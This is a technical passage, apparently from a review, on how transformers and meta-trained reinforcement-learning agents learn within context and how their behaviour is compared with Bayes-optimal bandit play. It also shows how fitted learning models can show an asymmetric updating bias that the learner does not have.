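With somewhat more than 94 chains, the network learned to handle new chains but later lost that ability, as it slowly memorised the training chains and reached a lower training loss. The time between gaining and losing the ability grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of training chains, so going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains would make it about four times as long. Beyond 7,000 chains, the network should never memorise. That figure is an extrapolation, because training runs are finite, but a second estimate, from the share of chains the network had memorised,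 gave about 5,000.

This upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In the stripped-down network, it rose roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions in the task vector, up to about 100. Removing one layer from the MLP that decodes the vector cut the threshold tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. The bottleneck is therefore more in storing and retrieving the chains' tables than in telling the chains apart.

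### Learning from context, then losing it

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already seen in-context learning fade in this way with Omniglot. They used only bursty sequences, whose context always contains the answer, and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as Chan and colleagues. Accuracy on the context test rose, then fell, and the ability eventually disappeared. The training loss kept decreasing throughout, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the decline.

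More characters raised the peak and slowed the decline. More drawings per character also raised the peak, but made the decline steeper. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, and with an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights similar to weight decay, prevented the decline throughout training, though too much brought it back. Penalising only the MLPs or only the image-processing layers also helped, but penalising only attention did not. This fits the idea that storing information in those layers displaces learning from context.

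The strategy that replaces in-context learning may still use the context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the loss of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, with only two labelled drawings before the one to be labelled. Suppose characters X and Y always have the labels 24 and 25 in training. The researchers swapped the labels in the context, showing X with 25 and Y with 24, and asked for the label of X. Early in training, the network answered 25, as the context indicated. Later, it answered 24, but it could hardly ever produce 24 unless that label appeared in the context. It had learned to find the stored label among those in the context and copy it.

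Both strategies use almost the same second layer. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier snapshots left the networks' behavior unchanged at every stage after the initial jump. After that jump, only the first layer changed, from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads usually called induction heads remained after the network had stopped learning new labels from context, so finding such heads is not enough to show that a network still learns this way.

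The shared second layer also helps explain why the temporary strategy appears at all. When labels changed with every sequence, so that only learning from context could work, networks trained from scratch learned very slowly. They learned quickly when the researchers gave them the second layer of a network that had finished the original training, even though that layer was by then used for the other strategy. The two strategies therefore compete for the first layer while helping to build the second.

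Singh and colleagues captured this in a small mathematical model with the loss

(E_context + μ) × E_stored + competition,

where each E is the error of one strategy. If μ is positive, only the stored strategy can bring the product to zero, so it wins in the end. If μ is zero, either can, and the faster one stays. They reasoned that learning from context was at a disadvantage because it had to match different drawings of the same character. When they made the relevant drawing in the context identical to the last one, in-context learning persisted, both in the small network and in a 12-layer one.

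### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict all these changes with one formula. They trained transformers on regression, on classification, and on drawing coloured balls from urns, which is the coin problem with more than two outcomes. In each case, they treated the network's prediction as a mixture:

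m × (memorising prediction) + (1 − m) × (generalising prediction).

The weight m depends on the amount of training N:

log [m / (1 − m)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average training loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run it. They fitted only γ, α and an exponent β that sets how strongly complexity counts.

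Early in training, N is small, ΔC dominates, and the network generalises. As N grows, the better fit of the memorising predictor outweighs its complexity. The network switches to memorising when N^(1−α) = ΔC/(γΔL). If α were 1/2, doubling the right-hand side would require four times as much training. More tasks raise ΔC, because there is more to store, so the time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. If the two predictors become nearly identical, ΔL approaches zero and the network may never switch.

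With three fitted numbers per setting, the formula closely reproduced the networks' predictions. In regression, for example, it explained 97% of the variance, including in conditions the researchers had not used for fitting. The formula also changes how to read "non-Bayesian" in Raventós and colleagues' title. Ridge regression is non-Bayesian if the prior is the list of training rules, but exactly Bayesian if the prior is the distribution those rules came from.

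The formula explains the cause less convincingly. It has no separate term for how fast each circuit forms, yet Gibson and colleagues moved the lower threshold by slowing one circuit. The fitted constants would have to account for that effect. Findings on long training also conflict. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, transformers only came closer to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues saw transformers drift slowly towards memorisation on the urn task, even with many urns. The conflict could be due to different tasks, different training lengths, or an upper threshold like the one at 7,000 chains.

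Network size also has mixed effects. Wider MLPs led to more memorisation in Wurgaft's experiments, but a wider residual stream slowed the loss of in-context learning in the 2023 Omniglot experiments.

### Does this happen in large language models?

Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so their experiment is hard to repeat with the text that language models learn from. The evidence for language models comes instead from snapshots that developers release during training.

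*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel. It tested snapshots of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, on prompts where a shortcut and the actual task give different answers. One test uses flipped labels. In another, the answers to a series of arithmetic problems are 1, 2 and 3, and the next problem is 68 − 60. A model that continues the series answers 4 instead of 8.

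On that second kind of test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. On flipped labels, models also switched back and forth between following the examples and using the usual meanings. Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Larger models followed the examples more often, but they switched too. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determine which one prevails. This resembles the competition in small networks, but they did not observe the competing circuits. The pattern also differs from transience because the ability comes back.

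Two other studies found no lasting loss of in-context learning in OLMo-2 7B. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the model could retrieve a label based on an item's class by 630 billion tokens of training, and still could at 3.9 trillion. The 1-billion-parameter version never could. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the model ranked the correct form of a word first on 53% of prompts after the main stage of training and on 64% after 5 billion more tokens, although the data mixture also changed at that point.

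It is therefore plausible that bursty, varied text encourages in-context learning, but the evidence is indirect. One-way transience has been found only in small networks. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, but suggested that the many rare words in text may delay transience in them.

### Checking whether an agent has memorised its tasks

These results are a warning to anyone training a small agent as an idealised learner. Suppose every training game pairs a slot machine that pays 80% of the time with one that pays 20%, in random order. Only two games are possible, and an agent can do very well by working out which one it is in. After a single loss on machine A, its estimate of A's payout rate should fall from 50% to 32%, and its estimate for B should rise to 68%, although it has never played B. A learner that treats the machines as independent, with uniform priors, would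 lower A to 33% and leave B at 50%. The two learners' estimates for A are so close that it would be hard to tell the learners apart from those alone.

An agent trained only on games with two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, may learn only to identify the 80% machine. A game in which A pays out 60% of the time and B pays out 90% would reveal this. If the agent starts with A and gets 12 wins and 8 losses, it would put the odds that A is the 80% machine at 256 to 1, so it would have no reason to try B. An agent that had learned to handle arbitrary machines would try B if enough pulls remained. High reward on the training games cannot distinguish these agents, and neither can new games with the same two payout probabilities.

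Researchers can avoid training on a short list of bandit tasks by drawing new payout probabilities for every game. If training tasks are limited, they need to hold some back for testing. *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference* (2019) does this for bandits with 5 and 20 machines, comparing training and validation performance for training sets of different sizes. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) sets a harder test by training a language model on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and evaluating it on different ones, including Mastermind and mazes.

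The small-network results also suggest repeating the check with several random seeds, because runs near a threshold can have completely different outcomes. An agent can lose the ability to learn in context while its training score improves, so it is best to test the same snapshot that will be compared with the language model.

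## Training an agent to learn within an episode, and checking it against the optimum

Two papers from November 2016 set out the procedure for building the kind of agent that Schubert and colleagues later compared with language models. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, both trained a recurrent network for reward on many different tasks, until it could learn a new one without any change to its weights. For bandits, the procedure is as follows:

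1. Draw a task from the task distribution, for instance two machines with payout probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and reset the network's internal state.
2. Let the network play a whole episode on that task. At each step, it receives its previous choice and the reward that followed, updates its internal state, and gives a probability for each possible choice.
3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that raises total reward.
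4. Repeat with new tasks, typically many thousands of times.
5. Freeze the weights and test the agent on tasks it has not seen.

Training looks for the weights w that give the highest value of

J(w) = Σ P(τ) E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_T | τ, w], summing over all tasks τ.

Here P(τ) is the task distribution, T is the length of an episode, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expectation E averages over randomness in the rewards and in the agent's own choices. The agent never receives τ, so it must infer the task from its past choices and rewards. If a task has several rounds, such as repeated attempts at one maze, the agent keeps its internal state between rounds and loses it only when the task changes.

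For step 3, both groups used policy-gradient methods. In the basic version, the weights change in proportion to

Σ A_t ∇ log π_w(a_t | h_t), summing over the steps of the episode.

π_w(a_t | h_t) is the probability that the network gave to its choice a_t after the history h_t, and ∇ log π_w is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. A_t is the reward from step t onwards minus the agent's estimate of that reward at step t. Choices followed by more reward than estimated therefore become more likely. Because A_t includes later rewards, training can favour a pull that usually loses but helps the agent choose better afterwards.

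Wang and colleagues measured success by regret. If the best machine pays out with probability μ* and the machine chosen at step t pays out with probability μ_t, the regret of an episode is Σ (μ* − μ_t). With machines that pay 80% and 60% of the time, each pull of the worse one adds 0.2, whether or not it wins. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 pulls each, a network with 48 units had lower regret on new two-machine games than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling. UCB adds a bonus to the estimated payouts of machines it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each machine from the posterior and plays the machine with the highest draw. The network did worse than the Gittins index, which scores each machine by its estimated payout and the value of learning more about it. Without past rewards as input, the network performed at chance.

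The algorithm that the network learns can be quite different from the one that trained it. In another of these experiments, the agent chose between two actions, each of which usually led to a different place, and one of the places usually gave a reward. Suppose "left" usually leads to X and "right" to Y, but the agent goes right, happens to land in X, and gets a reward. A learner that repeats any action followed by a reward would go right again. The trained agent tended to go left, which was more likely to lead back to X. A planner would do the same, but the algorithm that trained the agent does no planning. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible explanations.

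### How the tasks determine the best play

Suppose an agent has one pull left. Machine A has given four wins and two losses, and machine B has given one win. The best choice depends on the task distribution:

| Task distribution | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Best last pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent machines, uniform payout probabilities | 0.625 | 0.667 | B |
| One machine pays 75% of the time, the other 25% | 0.625 | 0.375 | A |

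When the machines are linked, as in the 80/20 games of the previous section, a win on B counts the same as a loss on A. A therefore has the equivalent of four wins and three losses, and is three times as likely as B to be the 75% machine.

Linked pairs also give the player no reason to explore, because pulling either machine reveals equally much about both. The player can always choose the machine with the higher estimated payout. Wang and colleagues trained agents on independent machines and on several sorts of linked pairs, then tested every agent on every sort of game. Agents trained on linked pairs did better than agents trained on independent machines when tested on linked pairs, but worse when tested on independent machines. Agents trained on 90/10 or 75/25 pairs also did well on other linked pairs, but those trained on 60/40 pairs did not.

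The best strategy also depends on episode length. In a game with eleven machines, one of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the machine that pays 5. With a single pull, the eleventh machine is the worst choice, since it pays 0.55 on average while a random one of the first ten pays 1.4. With five pulls, starting with the eleventh machine earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, while trying the first ten one by one and staying with the machine that pays 5 if it turns up earns 11. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on five-pull episodes, and it learned to pull the eleventh machine once and then pull the machine that pays 5.

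The right learning rate depends on the tasks, and should stay higher if payout probabilities can change during a game. Wang and colleagues trained an agent on games in which the probabilities changed either slowly or quickly, without telling it which. The learning rate estimated from its choices was higher in the fast-changing games, and the agent had lower regret than a learner with the best fixed rate.

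### How close training for reward gets

Duan and colleagues drew all payout probabilities uniformly and compared the total reward of several players, averaged over 1,000 games:

| Machines | Pulls | Random choice | Highest estimate | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
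| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The trained agent slightly outscored the Gittins index in the two shorter games. This is possible because the index is optimal for endless games with discounted rewards, but only approximately optimal for games with a fixed end. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the agent scored clearly below the index. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it then scored as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a good strategy that reinforcement learning had failed to find.

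The first row also shows that total reward can be a poor test of exploration. In the ten-pull game, a player who always picks the machine with the highest estimated reward does as well as one who follows the Gittins index, so an agent could match the optimum there without having learned to explore.

### Imitation instead of reward

A network can also learn to learn by imitation. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran an ordinary learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and recorded its progress from first attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these recordings from the actions, observations and rewards before it. Because the source algorithm keeps improving, the transformer has to predict the improvement as well, which requires a long enough context. In one navigation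 task, learning came close to optimal only when the context covered two to four rounds. When the recordings contained only expert play, the transformer failed to learn in context on most tasks.

The trained transformer learns much as the source algorithm does, but it can learn faster. When Laskin and colleagues trained it on only every tenth round of the recordings, it needed less experience than the source algorithm. But this training doesn't push it towards the Bayes-optimal strategy. If the source algorithm adjusts too much after losses, the transformer will probably learn to do the same.

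Imitation did generalise better in one test. In a game with ten machines, the good ones were odd-numbered in 95% of training games and even-numbered in 95% of test games. Agents trained for reward did badly on the test games, while a transformer trained to imitate UCB did nearly as well as UCB. The reward-trained agents' prior explains only part of this. An optimal agent with that prior would try the odd machines first but switch to the even ones after enough bad results, because its prior gives them a 5% chance of being the good ones. The reward-trained agents had probably not learned what to do in cases that were rare in training.

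Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the best action directly from a record of past play on a task. The best action is the one that someone who knew the task would choose, which for a bandit is the machine with the highest payout probability. As in the bag of coins, a network achieves the lowest loss by outputting posterior probabilities, here the probability that each machine is the best one. Choosing machines with those probabilities is Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues proved the equivalence on the assumption that the network fits the training distribution exactly and that the choices in the records depend only on what earlier play had revealed. In games with five machines, their Decision-Pretrained Transformer did about as well as Thompson sampling and UCB.

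However, Thompson sampling does not maximise J. If machine A has a 70% chance of being the best, Thompson sampling still picks another machine 30% of the time on the last pull, when exploring can no longer help. It would also never pull the eleventh machine in Wang and colleagues' game, because that machine is the best way to find the best one but is never the best itself. Training this way also requires the best action for every training task, although Lee and colleagues found that actions from agents trained separately on each task worked almost as well. Of these approaches, only training for total reward would ideally produce the Bayes-optimal player.

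### Larger worlds

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) scaled up reward-based training to a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The Adaptive Agent sees this world through a first-person camera and may have to discover, for example, which two objects turn into a third when they touch. In training, it had up to six rounds of 10 to 40 seconds on each task and kept its memory between rounds. One version trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks.

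On 1,000 new tasks, extra rounds improved the agent's score in over 80% of cases. On 30 tasks the researchers wrote by hand, the agent improved about as quickly as human players, though the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The agent failed at a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in the training world.

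The choice of network mattered much more here than in bandits, where a few counts can summarise the past. A plain recurrent network did not adapt successfully. When it could attend to its stored past states, it achieved most of the performance of a transformer, which did best. Larger transformers and longer memories also helped, particularly when the agent had several rounds to learn from.

The agent learned much better when training concentrated on tasks at the edge of its ability than when training drew tasks uniformly. But this selection makes the agent less useful as an idealised comparison, because its training tasks no longer follow a specified distribution and its prior is unknown. Nobody can compute the optimum for such a world either, so the Adaptive Agents Team measured scores relative to a version of the agent trained further on the test tasks.

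Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace the work from RL² to the Adaptive Agent. They argue that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell how far the abilities of large general models are genuine meta-learning. Researchers have also begun to train language models this way, as in the 2026 experiment with games mentioned earlier.

### Comparing the agent with the optimum

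Ortega and colleagues had argued that meta-training should lead to Bayes-optimal behaviour. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using 14 small tasks with known solutions, each 20 steps long. In ten of them, a recurrent network had to predict the next observation, such as a coin flip or a draw from a bell curve. The other four were two-armed bandits with win-or-lose or bell-curve payouts.

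In the prediction tasks, the optimum is the posterior predictive. In a win-or-lose bandit, one can find it by working backwards from the end. Let V_n be the value of the best play with n pulls left, given the record so far, and let p be the current estimate for a machine. With V_0 = 0,

V_n = the highest value, over the machines, of p × (1 + γV_{n−1} after a win) + (1 − p) × (γV_{n−1} after a loss).

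Take the earlier case of machine A with one win and one loss and machine B untried, so that both estimates are 1/2, but with two pulls left and γ = 1. Starting with A is worth

1/2 + 1/2 × 3/5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.05,

because the player stays with A after a win, when its estimate is 3/5, and switches to B after a loss. Starting with B is worth

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.083.

B is therefore better by only about 0.03 of a win. Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices to find good choices more quickly.

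The trained networks' predictions were almost identical to the optimal ones, and their rewards in the bandit games were almost the same as the optimal player's. In the examples shown, this still held when the researchers extended episodes to 30 steps. Ten training runs with different starting weights all converged on much the same behaviour.

The evidence is stronger for prediction than for bandits. Mikulik and colleagues compared the probabilities themselves in the prediction tasks, but only total reward in the bandits, because several bandit strategies can be equally good. As the example shows, a suboptimal choice may reduce reward only slightly, so an agent can earn nearly the optimal reward while choosing differently from the optimal strategy in many situations. A researcher who wants to compare how two learners respond to a win or a loss needs to check individual choices as well.

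### Can each system stand in for the other?

Mikulik and colleagues also asked whether the networks compute their answers in the same way as the optimal agent. They treated both as machines with an internal state. Each machine has a rule g that turns the current input x and state s into the next state, and a rule f that turns them into an output. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ translates every state of N into a state of M such that

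φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s)).

The first condition means that translating the state before or after a step gives the same result. The second means that M gives the same output from the translated state as N gives from the original. If each machine can simulate the other, they are computationally equivalent.

Neural networks will not satisfy these equations exactly, so the researchers measured how closely they hold. They gave the trained network and the optimal agent the same inputs, reduced the network's state to the two to four directions in which it varied most, and trained a second small network as φ. On new episodes, they measured the error in the translated states and the difference in the resulting outputs.

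The optimal agent simulated the trained networks very well, but the networks simulated the optimal agent well on some tasks and poorly on others. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks keep information they do not need. After heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, the optimal agent is in the same state, two heads and one tail, while a network may be in two different states that lead to the same prediction. A function can easily translate both network states into "two heads, one tail", but no function can translate that one state back into both. If the network's two states were at −1 and +1 on some scale, the translation with the smallest squared error would be 0, a state the network may never enter and from which its output could be wrong.

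Training doesn't push the network to merge such states, because keeping them apart doesn't reduce its reward. Part of the mismatch may also come from the method, because the researchers set all the directions they had dropped to their average values when they put a translated state into the network.

Untrained networks are an important control. In the bandit tasks, the translation φ from a network's state to the optimal agent's state was often about as accurate for untrained networks as for trained ones. A large random network tends to give every history its own state, and a flexible enough φ can recover the win and loss counts from that state. The trained and untrained networks could be told apart only by their outputs. Being able to read the counts from a network's activations is therefore poor evidence that the network uses them.

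### Good play without compact beliefs

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to a wider range of tasks, including bandits whose payouts change and the Tiger game, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent can listen before opening one. The ideal agent tracks a belief state, the probability distribution over the hidden facts given everything observed so far. In an ordinary bandit, the counts of wins and losses for each machine determine the belief state.

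Agents trained only for reward performed close to the optimum in most tasks. But mapping the belief states to the agents' internal states again gave large errors, so the agents had learned to perform well without compactly representing the information they had gathered.

Kuo and colleagues then split the agent into two networks. The first, a recurrent network, learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and summarised the history in a small layer. The second learned from reward which action to take given that summary. The small layer matched the ideal belief states much better than a layer of the same size in the conventional agents, so the layer's small size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training the first network on reward as well did not improve the match further.

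In the hardest version of Tiger and a version of the eleven-machine game, only the agent with the prediction objective approached the optimum. The conventional agent learned to pull the informative machine first but did not consistently use the clue it gave. Wang and colleagues' agent had solved a similar game, but they, unlike Kuo and colleagues, had made the clue easier to read by giving each possible reward its own input.

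The evidence that compact beliefs also help an agent generalise is weaker. When Kuo and colleagues trained agents on a changing Tiger game with 70% reliable hearing and tested them at 80%, the agent with the prediction objective scored about −16 and the conventional one about −26. However, the conventional agent had probably not mastered the training game, which would put it at a disadvantage in any such test.

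### Signs that training has failed

An agent is only useful as an idealised learner if its training has worked. These experiments show several ways in which it can fail:

- Training has not converged. Reward stays below the computed optimum, or runs that differ only in their random seed end up with different abilities. When Wang and colleagues trained agents to find out which of two unfamiliar images brought a reward, 43% of runs with their better network reached the maximum, and 26% with a simpler one. Their main bandit results average the best five of 100 runs with different training settings, so a typical run was probably worse.
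- The agent has too little memory. It performs as if early events had not happened. Mikulik and colleagues tried networks that saw only the last few steps, and short windows hurt them badly. In some tasks, a window as long as the episode almost closed the gap. Forgetting can also come from poor training. Duan and colleagues' maze agent usually remembered where the target was on its second attempt but sometimes searched for it again, which they expected a better training algorithm to improve.
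- The agent has memorised its tasks, so it does worse on new ones. The Adaptive Agent's larger version gained more than its smaller one when the pool grew from 200 million to 25 billion tasks, which suggests that larger networks overfit more easily to a small pool.
- The agent explores too little, or does not use what it finds. Total reward may hide this, so researchers should check whether the agent tries unfamiliar machines more readily when many pulls remain.
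- The agent fails outside its training distribution. This does not necessarily mean that training went wrong, since an optimal agent with the same prior might fail too. Where the tasks are simple enough, researchers can compute what that optimal agent would do in the new game. If it would have succeeded, the trained agent has not fully learned the optimal strategy.

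## Estimating how a learner updates from its choices, and how the estimate can mislead

When a trained agent and a language model have played the same games, researchers usually compare them by fitting a small learning model to each one's choices and outcomes, then comparing the fitted parameters. Psychologists have long used this method on people and animals, and Schubert and colleagues used it to find asymmetric updating in both language models and trained agents. But the parameters describe the learner only if the learning model is roughly right, and psychologists have recently debated a case where it may not be.

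### From estimates to choices

The usual starting point is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, named after two psychologists who studied conditioning in animals. The learner keeps an estimate Q of what each machine pays. After playing a machine and getting reward r, it changes that machine's estimate like this:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q).

This is the Bayesian rule for slot machines, except that the learning rate α stays constant instead of falling. To allow for asymmetric updating, researchers use two constants, α₊ for positive errors and α₋ for negative ones.

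Suppose a machine pays either 0 or 0.5, a learner's initial estimate is 0.25, and its learning rates are α₊ = 0.86 after a win and α₋ = 0.08 after a loss. A win raises the estimate by 0.86 × 0.25 to 0.465, and a loss then lowers it by 0.08 × 0.465 to about 0.43. If the loss comes first, the estimate falls to 0.23, and the win then raises it by 0.86 × 0.27 to about 0.46. The next table compares this learner with one that uses the average of the two rates after every outcome.

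| Two outcomes, in order | Estimate with rates 0.86 and 0.08 | Estimate with both rates 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 0.495 | 0.430 |
| Loss, win | 0.462 | 0.305 |
| Win, loss | 0.428 | 0.195 |
| Loss, loss | 0.212 | 0.070 |

After one win and one loss, the average reward is 0.25, but the asymmetric learner's estimate is close to the maximum of 0.5. This doesn't go away with experience. If the machine pays with probability p, the estimate settles, on average, where the upward and downward moves cancel:

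p α₊ (0.5 − Q) = (1 − p) α₋ Q.

For a machine that pays half the time, this gives Q = 0.46. For machines that pay 25% and 75% of the time, it gives 0.39 and 0.48, although their true averages are 0.125 and 0.375. The learner overrates both machines and greatly underestimates the difference between them.

Some experiments also show the learner what the other machine would have paid. The model then needs four learning rates, with one for good news and one for bad news about each machine. Psychologists call it a positivity bias when the learner gives more weight to good news than to bad news about the machine it chose. They call it a confirmation bias when the learner also gives more weight to bad news than to good news about the machine it rejected, since a loss there is also evidence that the choice was right.

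Researchers see only the choices, so they need a second rule that turns estimates into choices. The most common is the softmax rule:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q_A − Q_B))).

The parameter β, called the inverse temperature, sets how consistently the learner picks the machine with the higher estimate. If the estimates are 0.43 and 0.25, a learner with β = 10 picks the higher-rated machine 86% of the time, and one with β = 2 picks it 59% of the time.

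### Choosing between models

To fit such a model, a program tries different values for the rates and β. For each set of values, it goes through the recorded game and calculates the estimates before each choice, then the probability the model assigns to the choice the learner made. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-likelihood, ln L. The program keeps the values that maximize it.

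A model with two rates can always fit at least as well as a model with one, because it can set them equal. Researchers therefore penalise extra parameters, often with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of choices. The model with the lower BIC wins. With 96 choices, ln n is 4.56, so one more parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than about 2.3. In other words, it must make the whole record of choices about ten times as probable. Spread over 96 choices, this takes an increase of only about 2.4% in the typical probability per choice.

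A fairly weak regularity is therefore enough for BIC to select the model with the second rate. BIC also compares only the models on the researcher's list. If the learner does something that none of them includes, BIC can select the model with the second rate because that rate reproduces some of the same effect on choices.

### An unbiased learner with a fitted bias

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, tested the method on a learner whose updating is known to be unbiased, a Bayesian with a uniform prior playing machines that either pay or don't. After s wins in n observations of a machine, its estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the next outcome is a win, the estimate becomes (s + 2)/(n + 3), so it changes by

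(s + 2)/(n + 3) − (s + 1)/(n + 2) = (n − s + 1) / [(n + 2)(n + 3)].

The prediction error was 1 − (s + 1)/(n + 2) = (n − s + 1)/(n + 2). Dividing the change by the error gives a learning rate of 1/(n + 3).

If the next outcome is a loss, the estimate becomes (s + 1)/(n + 3). The change is −(s + 1)/[(n + 2)(n + 3)] and the error is −(s + 1)/(n + 2), so the rate is again 1/(n + 3). Godara notes that a similar derivation works for payouts drawn from a bell curve. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) rewrites Bayesian learning in a symmetric two-armed bandit as a Rescorla–Wagner rule with a changing rate.

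Godara then fitted the usual model, with constant learning rates, to the choices of Bayesian players who saw the outcomes of both machines. The fitted rates showed both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias, as they do when researchers fit the same model to people's choices.

The explanation has to do with how often a player switches machines. Suppose that after eight rounds A has won six times and B three times, so the Bayesian estimates are 0.7 and 0.4. In the ninth round, A loses and B wins. Here is what happens to three learners that all start this round from the same estimates:

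| Learner | New estimate for A | New estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, rate 1/11 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Constant rates of 0.3 for confirming and 0.05 for disconfirming outcomes | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The second learner now favours B, while the other two stay with A. A model with constant rates can therefore match the Bayesian learner's tendency to stay with A if it is biased. A single low rate, such as 0.09, would also keep A ahead, but the model would then update too slowly in the opening rounds, when the Bayesian learner moves by a third or a quarter of each error.

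Godara worked this out more generally for two machines with the same payout probability p. Let D be half the average squared difference between the two estimates. With the same rate α for all outcomes, D changes from one round to the next by

D ← (1 − α)² D + p(1 − p) α².

The first term shrinks the existing difference, and the second adds a new difference by chance. For a Bayesian learner and p = 1/2, the typical difference (the square root of 2D) reaches 0.25 after two rounds. It is still 0.13 after 24 rounds, when an outcome moves an estimate by less than 4% of the prediction error. So luck in the first few rounds gives one machine a lead, and low learning rates then preserve it. Under constant learning rates, a confirmation bias also reduces switching, but it does so by driving the estimates further apart.

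The derivation of equal rates is exact. The account of switching is less complete, because it relies on approximate averages and does not predict the size of the false bias in the fit. It still shows that a fitted asymmetry alone is not evidence that the learner updates asymmetrically.

It doesn't follow that people are Bayesian. Godara also fitted four models to the choices of people in a 2017 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and others, with these averages per person over 24 trials:

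| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | −9.48 | 22.13 |
| One constant rate | 2 | −9.12 | 24.59 |
| Two constant rates, for confirming and disconfirming outcomes | 3 | −6.89 | 23.31 |
| Four constant rates | 5 | −6.14 | 28.17 |

The Bayesian model has the lowest BIC and was the best model for most participants. The confirmation-bias model fits the choices better, and has a higher BIC only because of the penalty for its two extra parameters. With 24 trials, that penalty is 1.59 units of log-likelihood per parameter. The penalty under AIC, another common criterion, is 1 unit, and AIC would have favoured the confirmation-bias model on average. Godara accepts that there is no simple way to penalise complexity and suggests that people may combine some bias with falling learning rates.

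### Repeating a choice whatever its outcome

In 2018 Kentaro Katahira showed that perseveration, the tendency to repeat past choices whatever their outcomes, can look like a bias, just as falling learning rates can. For example, a player might pick A, lose, and pick A again out of habit. A model without habits can account for the repeated choice only through the player's value estimates, and a low learning rate for losses is enough to do so.

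Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, describe habits with a choice trace C for each machine. After every choice, the chosen machine's trace moves towards 1 and the other's towards 0:

C_chosen ← C_chosen + τ (1 − C_chosen), and C_other ← C_other − τ C_other.

The softmax rule then adds the traces to the estimates:

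P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q_A − Q_B) − φ (C_A − C_B))).

The player tends to repeat choices if φ is positive and to alternate if it is negative. The parameter τ sets how quickly the influence of past choices fades. With τ = 1, only the last choice counts. With τ = 0.5, three choices of A in a row raise its trace from 0 to 0.875. At φ = 1.5, a player who rates the machines equally would then pick A again 79% of the time.

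The researchers simulated players with φ = 1.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 for both wins and losses. When they fitted a model with two rates and no trace, the rate for wins came out clearly higher. Conversely, players with unequal rates and no habits appeared to have habits when the fitted model had a trace but only one rate. A hybrid model with two rates and a trace gave roughly the right answer in every case.

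They then fitted these models to people's choices. The next table shows t-values for the difference between the two rates when people saw only the outcome of the machine they chose. A t-value is the average difference divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about -2 rarely arise by chance, and a positive value means the rate was higher for good news.

| Participants | No trace | Trace of the last choice only | Gradual trace |
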